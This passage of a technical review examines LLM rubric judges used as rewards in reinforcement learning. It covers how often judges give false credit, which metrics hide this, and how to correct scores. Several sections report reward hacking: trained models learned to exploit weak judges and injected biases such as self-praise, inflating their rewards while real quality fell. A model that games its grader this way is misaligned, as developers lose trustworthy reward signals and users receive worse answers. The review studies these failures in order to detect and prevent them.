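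Some models are also more likely than others to find such an error. In one study in the review, two Qwen models began exploiting a flawed test after seeing a few examples, while a Llama model of similar size exploited it little or not at all. This matters because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Training runs with rubric judges

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the closest evidence on false credit from rubric judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. The four main runs differed only in the judge and the questions.

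Every 25 training steps, they tested the model on 300 new questions. The three-model panel from their comparison of judges graded the same answers with the same rubrics, this time giving credit only when all three members agreed that an answer met a criterion. The panel's verdicts did not affect training.

A rising score from the training judge could reflect better answers, more false credit, or both. To separate these, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. For each criterion, let *w* be its weight. Let *n* be 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous test, and 0 otherwise. Let *r* be 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise. Then

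exploitation rate = Σ *wnr* / Σ *wn*

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%. The table shows this rate for all four runs and the medical models' scores on HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel graded.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
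| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench before training | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3 (step 200) | 31.9 (step 350) |
| HealthBench at step 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited points were false credit. The researchers repeated this run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the larger models' answers higher scores overall, but the false-credit rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

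The exploitation rate can exaggerate how much the problem grows. Once a model reliably meets a criterion, that criterion no longer counts as newly credited, so fewer real improvements may be left as training continues. False credit can then make up a larger share of new credits even if the judge makes no more errors than before. But the rate also misses some false credit, because it counts a credit as false only when all three panel members reject the criterion.

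The HealthBench scores are more convincing evidence of harm. After step 200, the model trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its improvement, while that judge's score for it kept rising. GPT-4o-mini's J on medical criteria was about 0.6 before training, based on the error rates estimated earlier, so random errors should have slowed progress but not caused a decline. However, the decline was only 1.5 points, and each combination of judge and subject had only one run.

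Even at step 450, the model trained with the weak judge scored 6.3 points higher on HealthBench than it had before training. Stopping at step 200 would have achieved about three quarters of the best gain seen with the strong judge, but the weak judge's score didn't show when to stop.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible warning sign that can be measured without another judge. They asked the model to answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. These answers became more likely when training was working. The measure followed the panel's score closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the measure stopped improving partway through training.

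Every criterion in these runs had a positive weight, so they do not directly test what happens when a judge misses violations. The results for triggerable errors suggest that training would probably make a certain kind of dangerous advice more common if the judge never recognizes it and it also helps answers earn positive points, for example by making them more specific.

If certain content triggers false alarms, training could also teach a model to evade them as described in the previous section, for example by leaving out every dose. The arithmetic models could avoid false penalties and still give the right answer in another form, but an answer without a dose may be useless to a patient who needs one. None of the experiments described here tests these predictions.

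### What the rubric leaves out

Some of the harm in these runs came from the rubrics, so a better judge would not fix it. The panel compared the medical model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

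| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model covered more but did worse on everything else. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this by mostly rewarding added content. They sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 questions and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a safety disclaimer or a writing style. Only 8.6% depended on the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence-based criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its largest gain was on safety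 disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every false or irrelevant statement a model might make. In training, a fault that no criterion covers has the same effect as a violation that the judge always misses.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer and to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect barely changed. The longer answers may have contained more errors simply because they contained more claims. A more direct test would be to change the balance of the criteria and train again, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave for future work.

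The 78.4% figure also depends on the judges' instructions, which favored the untrained model. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. The results were less one-sided on HealthBench, where the judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of questions, excluding ties, and gave it an overall rating only 0.24 points higher.

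Training with a better judge reduced the loss of quality. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Rubric design and judge accuracy both affect quality, but improving one does not remove the harm caused by flaws in the other.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's errors a model has learned to exploit. To make this visible, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added one known bias at a time. One judge scored each answer against its rubric. A second judge checked only for a chosen feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it was present. The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and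 the model's praise for its own answer.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, for a total of eight runs. In six runs, the model exploited the bias, and the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stopped improving or fell. The model did not exploit the blessing phrases on the instruction-following tasks or the format bias on HealthBench. The researchers think these features were too rare in those settings for the model to discover in time.

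Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Biases that went along with good answers tended to appear first. The researchers measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which compares how common a feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful ones.

| Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
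|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |

Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that rare triggers spread when they accompany correct answers. A short trial run could also miss a serious bias, since there was no sign of two of these six problems in the first 400 steps.

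Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread quickly, except for the format bias in the instruction-following run. When the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it used the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. This suggests that an error is less likely to dominate training if it is hard for the model to trigger.

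The biases also reduced performance on the original tasks. Training without an added bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bias, the score fell to 36.1. With the other two biases that the model exploited on HealthBench, the scores were 43.2 and 44.4. After training with any of these three biases, the model did worse on a test of instruction following than it had before training.

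The effect in these experiments is probably larger than most real biases would produce. The 0.5 bonus is very large, since the researchers counted a rubric score above 0.5 as success. The second judge also added it to both good and bad answers, whereas false credit on a single criterion raises the score only when the answer fails that criterion. The study shows how a model can discover and exploit a bias, but the size of its losses is not a good estimate for an ordinary rubric judge.

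### Errors that did little harm

A judge can give a lot of false credit without damaging training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang trained one group of models with these tests and another with about 105 stricter tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main analysis in advance.

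The main experiment used a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters and five runs per group. After 400 steps, the weaker tests had inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the models trained with the stricter tests did only 0.20 points better on new problems (with a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.75 points). Two other small models gave similar results.

Zhang examined all 2,821 cases in the main experiment where a program passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. About 48% of these programs were definitely wrong, so the false credit was real but smaller than it first appeared. The share of false credit stayed level during training, and the untrained models were already writing the same kinds of wrong programs.

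One likely reason the results differ from Mahmoud and colleagues' is that the errors were specific to individual problems. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is usually useless for the next, whereas a habit such as mentioning the right topic without the required detail can earn false credit on thousands of rubrics. Zhang's results show that persistent false credit is not enough to cause a decline, because the model also needs a way to earn more of it. But these results come from small models and short training runs, so they do not rule out exploitation by a stronger model.

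Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training can tolerate many errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and sometimes inverted the test results for all the answers in a group at once. When they did this to up to 20% of groups, the model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of its score when trained without errors. At 30%, it was about 2 points lower. The confidence intervals allow for larger losses, of up to 2.9 points at the 20% level.

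Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability *x*, the average advantage is (1 - *x*) - *x* = 1 - 2*x* times the correct one. That factor is Youden's J for an error rate of *x* in both directions. At *x* = 20%, the average advantage is 60% of its correct size and keeps the correct sign.

Errors seemed more harmful when they hit answers separately than when they hit a whole group. At an error rate of 10%, the best scores averaged about 0.86 with separate errors and about 0.89 with group errors, compared with 0.90 without errors. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. Rubric judges probably make both kinds of error, because a misunderstood criterion can affect every answer to a question, while a misleading phrase may appear in only some of them.

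The results were worse when a small language model replaced the tests. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the trained model's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the scores the judge gave it rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the test results that should have passed, but the smaller one had lower precision.

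Plesner and colleagues say their results do not establish that precision matters more than recall, although *Checking the Checkers* cites their work as advising developers to prioritize precision. The two judges graded answers from different models as training went on, and precision falls when there are fewer right answers to accept, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. There was also only one run with each judge.

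They also tried 25 combinations of false credit and false penalty rates, but this experiment could not have shown which error is worse. For each group of answers, the program determined separately whether to turn all failed tests into passes and whether to turn all passed tests into failures. The advantages were correct if it did neither and reversed if it did both. If it did only one, every answer in the group had the same score, so the model learned nothing from that group.

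If the false credit rate is 5% and the false penalty rate is 40%, the advantages are correct in 57% of groups, reversed in 2% and erased in 41%. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages, so the model receives the same mixture of signals. The best scores for this pair were 0.891 and 0.887. Other swapped pairs differed by as much as 0.026, but because the design treats the two errors identically, these differences are due to chance and can't show whether false credit or false penalty is worse.

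## What does pooled accuracy hide, and what should be reported instead?

Pooled accuracy hides which criteria a judge gets wrong and whether its errors raise or lower scores. A more useful report counts right and wrong verdicts for each criterion and gives the number of real cases and an uncertainty interval for each error rate.

Suppose two judges give verdicts on the same 1,000 cases. Of these, 900 concern positive criteria and 100 concern negative ones, and 10 of those 100 are real violations.

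| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on positive criteria (of 900) | 810 | 801 |
| Violations caught (of 10) | 0 | 9 |
| False alarms (of 90 clean cases) | 0 | 10 |
| Right verdicts in total (of 1,000) | 900 | 890 |
| Pooled accuracy | 90% | 89% |

Judge A never flags a violation, so it would do just as well on the negative criteria without reading the answers. It still has higher pooled accuracy than Judge B. Calculating accuracy on the negative criteria alone doesn't correct the ranking, because A gets 90 of the 100 right and B gets 89.

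B misses 9 fewer violations than A but makes 19 more errors of other kinds. So B is the better judge if a missed violation is more than about 2.1 times as bad as one of those other errors.

### Macro-F1, balanced accuracy and kappa

Researchers often replace accuracy with a statistic that is harder to inflate by favoring the common verdict. One is macro-F1, which HealthBench uses. Let *a* be the number of met cases the judge marks as met, *d* the number of unmet cases it marks as unmet, and *e* the total number of wrong verdicts. Then

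F1 for "met" = 2*a* / (2*a* + *e*)

F1 for "unmet" = 2*d* / (2*d* + *e*)

macro-F1 = the average of the two

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses macro-F1 as its main measure because met criteria were less common than unmet ones.

Balanced accuracy, used earlier for RuVerBench, averages a judge's accuracy on met cases and on unmet ones. Cohen's kappa instead corrects agreement for chance. *AdversaBench* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, gives the formula

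κ = (*P*ₒ - *P*ₑ) / (1 - *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if both sides gave their verdicts independently, each at its usual rate.

To calculate these statistics for the two judges, suppose that half of the 900 positive cases are really met and that each judge's errors on them split as evenly as possible between false credit and false penalty.

| | A, all verdicts | B, all verdicts | A, negative criteria | B, negative criteria |
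|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

A scores better on every statistic when all verdicts are pooled, but on the negative criteria alone, every statistic except accuracy shows that A is useless. Separating the criteria by sign therefore matters more than choosing a better statistic for the whole set.

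Even then, neither macro-F1 nor balanced accuracy accounts for how serious each kind of error is. The macro-F1 formula adds both kinds of error in *e*. Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, so a judge that misses 20% of violations and flags 5% of clean answers gets the same score, 0.875, as one that misses 5% and flags 20%.

Balanced accuracy gives a missed violation and a false alarm different weights only when one kind of case is rarer than the other. With 10 violations and 90 clean cases, each missed violation lowers balanced accuracy by 5 percentage points and each false alarm lowers it by about 0.6. If violations were more common than clean cases, a false alarm would count for more.

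### What HealthBench's 0.709 leaves open

OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the judge in HealthBench, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' labels. Agnoli and colleagues later obtained 0.707 on their sample, so the figure is reproducible. But very different judges could have the same score. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met in these data. At that rate, each of these two hypothetical judges would have a macro-F1 of 0.71:

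| | Unmet criteria marked as met | Met criteria marked as unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 54% | 8% |
| Strict judge | 22% | 25% |

The 0.709 also comes from a small part of the benchmark. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians' labels cover only 34 general criteria. HealthBench has 48,562 distinct criteria, so the comparison tests almost none of the specific claims that physicians wanted answers to avoid.

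In Zheng and colleagues' Chinese medical benchmark, the judge's macro-F1 does not show that it is stricter than the physicians. On 82,500 verdicts, GPT-5.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.779 against one group of physicians and 0.738 against another. The two groups agreed with each other at an average of 0.772, so by this measure the judge looks nearly as good as a physician. However, it marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. With 30 criteria per case, that is about four or five fewer criteria credited per answer.

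A signed difference, the judge's rate of "met" verdicts minus the reference rate, would have revealed this. It should be calculated separately for each criterion, because opposite errors on different criteria can cancel out when the criteria are pooled.

### Chance correction and rare violations

Kappa can understate agreement when almost every case has the same label, which is the opposite of accuracy's problem. Two sets of verdicts can match nearly all the time and still have a kappa close to zero, because most of the matches would be expected by chance.

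*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges gave the same verdict on an answer after it was translated. One judge, Command-A, had 98.67% agreement across six languages on whether advice in regulated fields such as finance was safe, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. GPT-4o-mini had 100% agreement, and the study gives no alpha for it because its verdicts didn't vary. Reporting both agreement and alpha makes the imbalance in the verdicts visible, but neither figure shows whether the judge recognizes unsafe advice.

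Some researchers avoid kappa for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, for its human annotators. This may be reasonable for annotators who nearly always agree, but it would be a poor way to check a judge on rare harms. PABAK is twice the raw agreement, minus 1, so on the negative criteria Judge A scores 0.80 and Judge B scores 0.78. Their AC1 scores are 0.89 and 0.85. Both statistics rank Judge A first even though it catches nothing, so its kappa of zero is more informative here.

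Kappa still doesn't transfer well between datasets. If Judge B's error rates stayed the same but violations fell from 10% of cases to 1%, its kappa on the negative criteria would fall from 0.56 to 0.12.

High agreement can also mislead when labels are less skewed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, which compares pairs of chatbot answers, and found that agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. The best judge had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. An uneven distribution of labels is a more likely explanation for the gap than the balanced labels the study cites, because the best judge's figures imply that chance alone would produce 69% agreement, compared with 50% for two equally common labels.

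Statistics that need no reference labels cannot measure a judge's accuracy. One example is KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calculated a KR-20 of 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on short science answers and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would have had practically the same value as Haiku, so 0.52 is not evidence that Haiku is an unreliable judge.

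### Why pooling hides the direction of errors

Combining positive and negative criteria can make a judge look strict when it is lenient, or the reverse. Judge A marks 45 unmet criteria as met and 55 met criteria as unmet, so it looks slightly strict. But 10 of those 55 are negative criteria, where the judge missed a violation and so raised the score. So 55 of its 100 errors are false credit and 45 are false penalties.

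Judge B, by contrast, looks lenient because it marks 60 unmet criteria as met and only 50 met criteria as unmet. But ten of the 60 are false alarms, which wrongly penalize the answer, and one of the 50 is a missed violation, which wrongly credits it. Judge B therefore gives more false penalties (59) than false credits (51).

### A report for each criterion

Zhu recommends reporting the false-credit and false-penalty rates for every line of a checklist. In his data, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 4.72% of verdicts overall, but it credited 10.4% of absent elements and rejected only 0.1% of present ones. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could remove many errors by rewriting a few lines. The answers were artificial and often repeated the checklist's wording exactly, so error rates on real rubrics are probably higher.

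For each criterion, the report should start with four counts: met cases marked as met, met cases marked as unmet, unmet cases marked as met, and unmet cases marked as unmet. Readers can calculate any of the statistics above from these counts, but they can't recover the counts from a single statistic.

The table shows part of such a report for Judge B, assuming that the 100 negative verdicts come from two criteria and 50 of the positive verdicts come from a third. The intervals use the Wilson method, which works better than the usual approximation when counts are small.

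| | "Recommends a dangerous dose" (-8) | "Uses unexplained jargon" (-2) | "Advises urgent care" (+8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, marked met | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Met, marked unmet | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unmet, marked met | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Unmet, marked unmet | 39 | 41 | 24 |
| Precision | 3/10 = 30% | 6/9 = 67% | 18/24 = 75% |
| Recall | 3/4 = 75% | 6/6 = 100% | 18/20 = 90% |
| 95% interval for recall | 30% to 95% | 61% to 100% | 70% to 97% |

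Judge B's recall of 9 out of 10 now looks less impressive, because the judge caught all six uses of jargon but missed one of the four dangerous doses.

For "advises urgent care", the dangerous error is false credit, which recall does not measure. The judge credited 6 of the 30 answers that lacked the advice, a false-credit rate of 20% (interval 10% to 37%). The report should therefore include this rate for a severe positive criterion, and the relevant case count is the number of answers that do not meet the criterion.

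Summaries can then group criteria by both sign and severity. In this example, the judge missed 1 of 4 severe violations and gave false credit for 6 of 30 severe omissions. Combining the two would again hide which problem the judge has.

Graders need a written severity scale before their results can be summarized by severity. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions in AI-written clinical notes, models graded how serious each omission was. With a written scale, two models from different families agreed with a kappa of 0.66. Without one, two models from the same family had a kappa of only 0.18, although their raw agreement was 66%. The scale also made the models grade more severely, so it affects which errors appear in the most serious group.

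A few papers already publish much of this information:

- *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of multi-step reasoning, checked its judge against human verdicts on 2,598 answers. For each criterion it reports the number of real failures, agreement, an F1 score for detecting failures, balanced accuracy, kappa and the signed difference in failure rates.
- *CLR-voyance* (2026), which uses rubrics for hospital decisions, reports precision, recall and kappa, but breaks down only F1 by type of criterion.
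- *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives all four counts, as percentages, for a judge of legal answers. Agreement with human raters was 88.3%, but 10.8% of verdicts wrongly rejected an answer and only 0.9% wrongly accepted one. The judge therefore put the tested model's accuracy at 62.1% when the human figure was 72.0%.

Accuracy breakdowns by category are useful but incomplete. In RuVerBench, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 83.0% on coding tasks but only 72.1% on criteria about tool use, and these figures don't show whether false credit or false penalty was more common.

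The report should also count cases where the judge gave no usable verdict. Zhu excluded 30 of 210 answers because the judge's output did not contain ten clear verdicts. Counting all the missing verdicts as errors would raise the error rate from 4.72% to 18.3%.

### Precision and the frequency of violations

Precision depends on how common violations are, even if the judge does not change. If *x* is the share of cases with a violation, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false alarm rate, then

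precision = *rx* / (*rx* + *f*(1 - *x*))

Judge B catches 90% of violations and flags 11.1% of clean cases. The table shows its precision at different violation rates.

| Cases with a violation | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 8% |

At a 1% violation rate, more than nine out of ten flags are false alarms. Adding violations to a test set therefore makes precision look better than it is in ordinary use. Recall and the false alarm rate change less between test and ordinary use, provided the added cases resemble ordinary ones. Researchers can combine these two measures with the ordinary violation rate to estimate precision in use, and they should report the violation rate in both settings.

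### How many real cases are enough?

A recall of 9 out of 10 is weak evidence. If *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of real violations and *z* is 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 - *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If a judge catches 9 out of 10 violations, the interval for its recall runs from about 60% to 98%, so it may miss almost none of the violations or as many as four in ten. The table shows how the interval narrows with more violations if observed recall stays at 90%.

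| Real violations | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
| 30 | 27 | 74% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |

These intervals assume that the cases are independent, which is often false. Twenty answers to one question may contain the same mistake, and a judge that misses it once will probably miss it again. Zhu allowed for this by resampling whole questions, which gave an interval of 5.5% to 15.5% for the rate of false credit. Treating the roughly 800 verdicts as independent would have given a narrower interval, about 8% to 13%.

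Because violations are rare, checking only the answers that the judge flags saves work, but it measures the judge's precision and not how many violations the judge missed.

Suppose Judge B grades 10,000 answers, of which 100 contain a violation. It flags 1,190 answers, including 90 of the 100 violations, and clears the other 8,810. Physicians read 200 of the cleared answers and find no violations. That result is still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 1.5% among cleared answers, or roughly 130 missed violations. The physicians therefore could not rule out recall as low as 41%, although the true figure is 90%.

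Researchers can find violations more efficiently by looking where they are likely, using features chosen independently of the judge's verdicts. They can take more answers from high-risk questions or weaker models, have experts label all of them, and calculate the judge's recall. Afrasyab did this in the study of overconfident medical answers described earlier.

If the sampling rates are known, evaluators can weight the answers so that the sample represents ordinary answers again. An answer from a group sampled at 50% counts twice, and one from a group sampled at 5% counts 20 times. A few heavily weighted cases can dominate the estimate, so the report should also give the unweighted counts. Some random sampling is still necessary, because a search based on expected problems will miss unexpected ones.

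Many criteria will never have enough cases of their own. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, about 42% of the 75,000 criteria appear in only one case. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) applied the same seven criteria to every reply to a user with psychosis, and still had only 64 replies per criterion. Most of those criteria describe a fault, such as validating a delusion, so the number of replies that actually have a given fault could be much smaller than 64.

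The practical solution is to group similar criteria, for example all severe penalties for wrong doses. Researchers should choose the groups before seeing the judge's errors, and keep positive and negative criteria separate. Like pooling, grouping can hide a judge's failure on a single criterion. If a judge catches all 10 violations of each of four criteria and none of the 10 violations of a fifth, the group's recall is still 80%. The report should also list the counts for each criterion, even when they are too small to support a separate estimate.

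### Limits of the reference labels

All these statistics depend on labels that may be wrong or disputed. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 HealthBench cases, each consisting of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because 94.1% of all cases had exactly two graders, a disagreement usually meant a tie, with no majority to serve as the reference.

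Borgohain and Mariathas argue that disagreement between physicians limits how high a judge's macro-F1 can be, and that GPT-4.1's 0.709 mainly reflects this limit. A rough calculation supports part of the argument. If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases and each marks 77% of criteria as met, their macro-F1 with each other should be about 0.68, which matches the 0.681 that Agnoli and colleagues found. But a judge that followed the physicians when they agreed and guessed when they disagreed would score about 0.84, well above GPT-4.1's 0.709.

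That ceiling is probably too high, because two physicians can make the same mistake. If all the disagreement came from independent errors, a judge that always gave the correct verdict would score about 0.78. Physician disagreement therefore seems to explain most, but not all, of the gap between 0.709 and 1. A judge that matches the agreement between two physicians may still be able to improve, since errors by both physicians lower that figure.

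Some of the disagreement among physicians may be avoidable. They split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% of cases with real medical uncertainty and 13.2% of cases without uncertainty. Adding the missing information might help, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Differences in physicians' overall leniency explain just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so removing a few unusually strict or lenient graders would not reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas also could not predict disagreements well from features of the text. Adding graders is more dependable, and a report can then give the judge's results separately for unanimous and disputed cases.

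The problem with HealthBench's original labels also appears in *JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese adaptation. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts before discussing their differences, with a kappa of 0.51.

When violations are rare, even small labeling errors matter. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers contain a violation, and the labelers find all 10 but also wrongly label 1% of the clean answers as violations. The reference labels then include about 20 violations, half of them false, and a perfect judge would appear to have a recall of only 50%. It is worth having a second reviewer check every labeled violation, as well as disputed answers that the first reviewer called clean.

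Human graders should not see the judge's verdicts before giving their own, because labels influenced by the judge would exaggerate its accuracy. In *Exposía* (2026), a dataset from a university writing course, 88% of final scores were identical to a model's proposed scores among instructors who saw the proposals, compared with 77% among instructors who did not see them. This is some evidence of the risk, though the comparison is imperfect because the two groups had different instructors. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* used a safer procedure, in which three senior physicians graded independently without seeing the judge's verdicts and the majority determined each label.

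### Measuring again during training

A judge's error rates may change during training, because the model's answers change and the model can learn to trigger the judge's errors. *Checking the Checkers* therefore recommends measuring these rates on that model's answers at both the start and the end of training.

One study in the review tested a judge that had no correct answers to consult. As the models it graded became stronger, the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A judge's error rates can therefore depend on how strong the graded model is and how hard the problem is. The tests were run outside training, so they don't show how much error rates change in a typical training run.

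The review's proposed protocol covers more than the judge's error rates. The main items that apply to rubric judges are:

- **The judge:** its identity and version, and whether it grades criteria separately or together.
- **Its errors:** both error rates, or Youden's J with an interval, as well as the rate of invalid responses and the results of deliberate attempts to fool it.
- **The training run:** a trusted score beside the training reward, results for both the best and the final version of the model, and the variation between repeated runs.
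- **The data:** checked reference labels and, where possible, the judge's published verdicts.

The protocol treats J as an alternative to the two error rates. J alone is not enough for rubrics, because it doesn't show whether the judge gives more false credit or more false penalties. The protocol addresses rewards for whole answers, so researchers using rubrics would need to apply it to each criterion or group of criteria.

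Comparing agreement by criterion from year to year can also reveal problems that an overall figure hides. In *Exposía*, GPT-5.2's overall agreement with instructors on peer reviews was 0.87 in one year and 0.85 in the next, but its agreement on the "Feed Forward" criteria fell from 0.87 to 0.60. The drop is a reason to inspect those criteria, but it doesn't prove that the judge got worse, because the instructors' grading may also have changed.

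The frequency of violations also needs a new measurement, because precision changes with it.

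## Can known error rates be used to correct scores and rewards?

If developers know a judge's recall and specificity on a criterion, they can correct the average score by estimating how many answers really meet the criterion. However, the estimate can be very uncertain, especially for rare violations, and the correction can't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

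Specificity is the share of unmet cases that the judge marks as unmet. The share of unmet cases marked as met is therefore 1 - specificity. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate in the earlier equation for the rate a judge reports gives

judged rate = (recall + specificity - 1) × true rate + (1 - specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity - 1) / (recall + specificity - 1)

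The denominator is Youden's J statistic. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge marks "advises urgent care" as met in 80% of answers, with a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.70 - 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 - 1) = 0.50/0.65, or about 0.77. In 1,000 answers, about 769 would give the advice and 231 would not. The judge would credit about 731 of the first group and 69 of the second, for the reported total of 800.

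The correction is much more fragile when a violation is rare. Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.50 and reports a dangerous dose in 12% of answers. The table shows how the corrected rate depends on specificity.

| Specificity | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.04/0.42 = 9.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.02/0.40 = 5.0% |
| 0.88 | 0.00/0.38 = 0% |
| 0.86 | -0.02/0.36 = -5.6% |

If the specificity were 0.88, false alarms alone would account for the whole 12%. Telling 0.90 from 0.88 is hard because estimating a specificity of 0.90 to within 2 percentage points takes about 860 human-labeled clean answers.

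### How uncertainty grows as J shrinks

Researchers estimate recall and specificity on a calibration set, a group of answers that have both human labels and the judge's verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this set. Let *q* be the judged rate among *n* answers, *x* the corrected rate, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity. Let *m*₁ and *m*₀ be the numbers of met and unmet cases in the calibration set. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the squared standard error is

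(*q*(1 - *q*)/*n* + (1 - *x*)² *s*(1 - *s*)/*m*₀ + *x*² *r*(1 - *r*)/*m*₁) / J²

Since J² is in the denominator, halving J doubles the interval's width if the other terms stay the same. Having the judge grade more answers shrinks only the first term.

With 100 met and 100 unmet calibration cases and an unlimited number of judged answers, the 95% interval for "advises urgent care" is about 0.77 ± 0.06, which includes the uncorrected 0.80. For the dangerous dose, the interval is 0.05 ± 0.14, so the data are consistent with anything from no violations to violations in nearly a fifth of answers.

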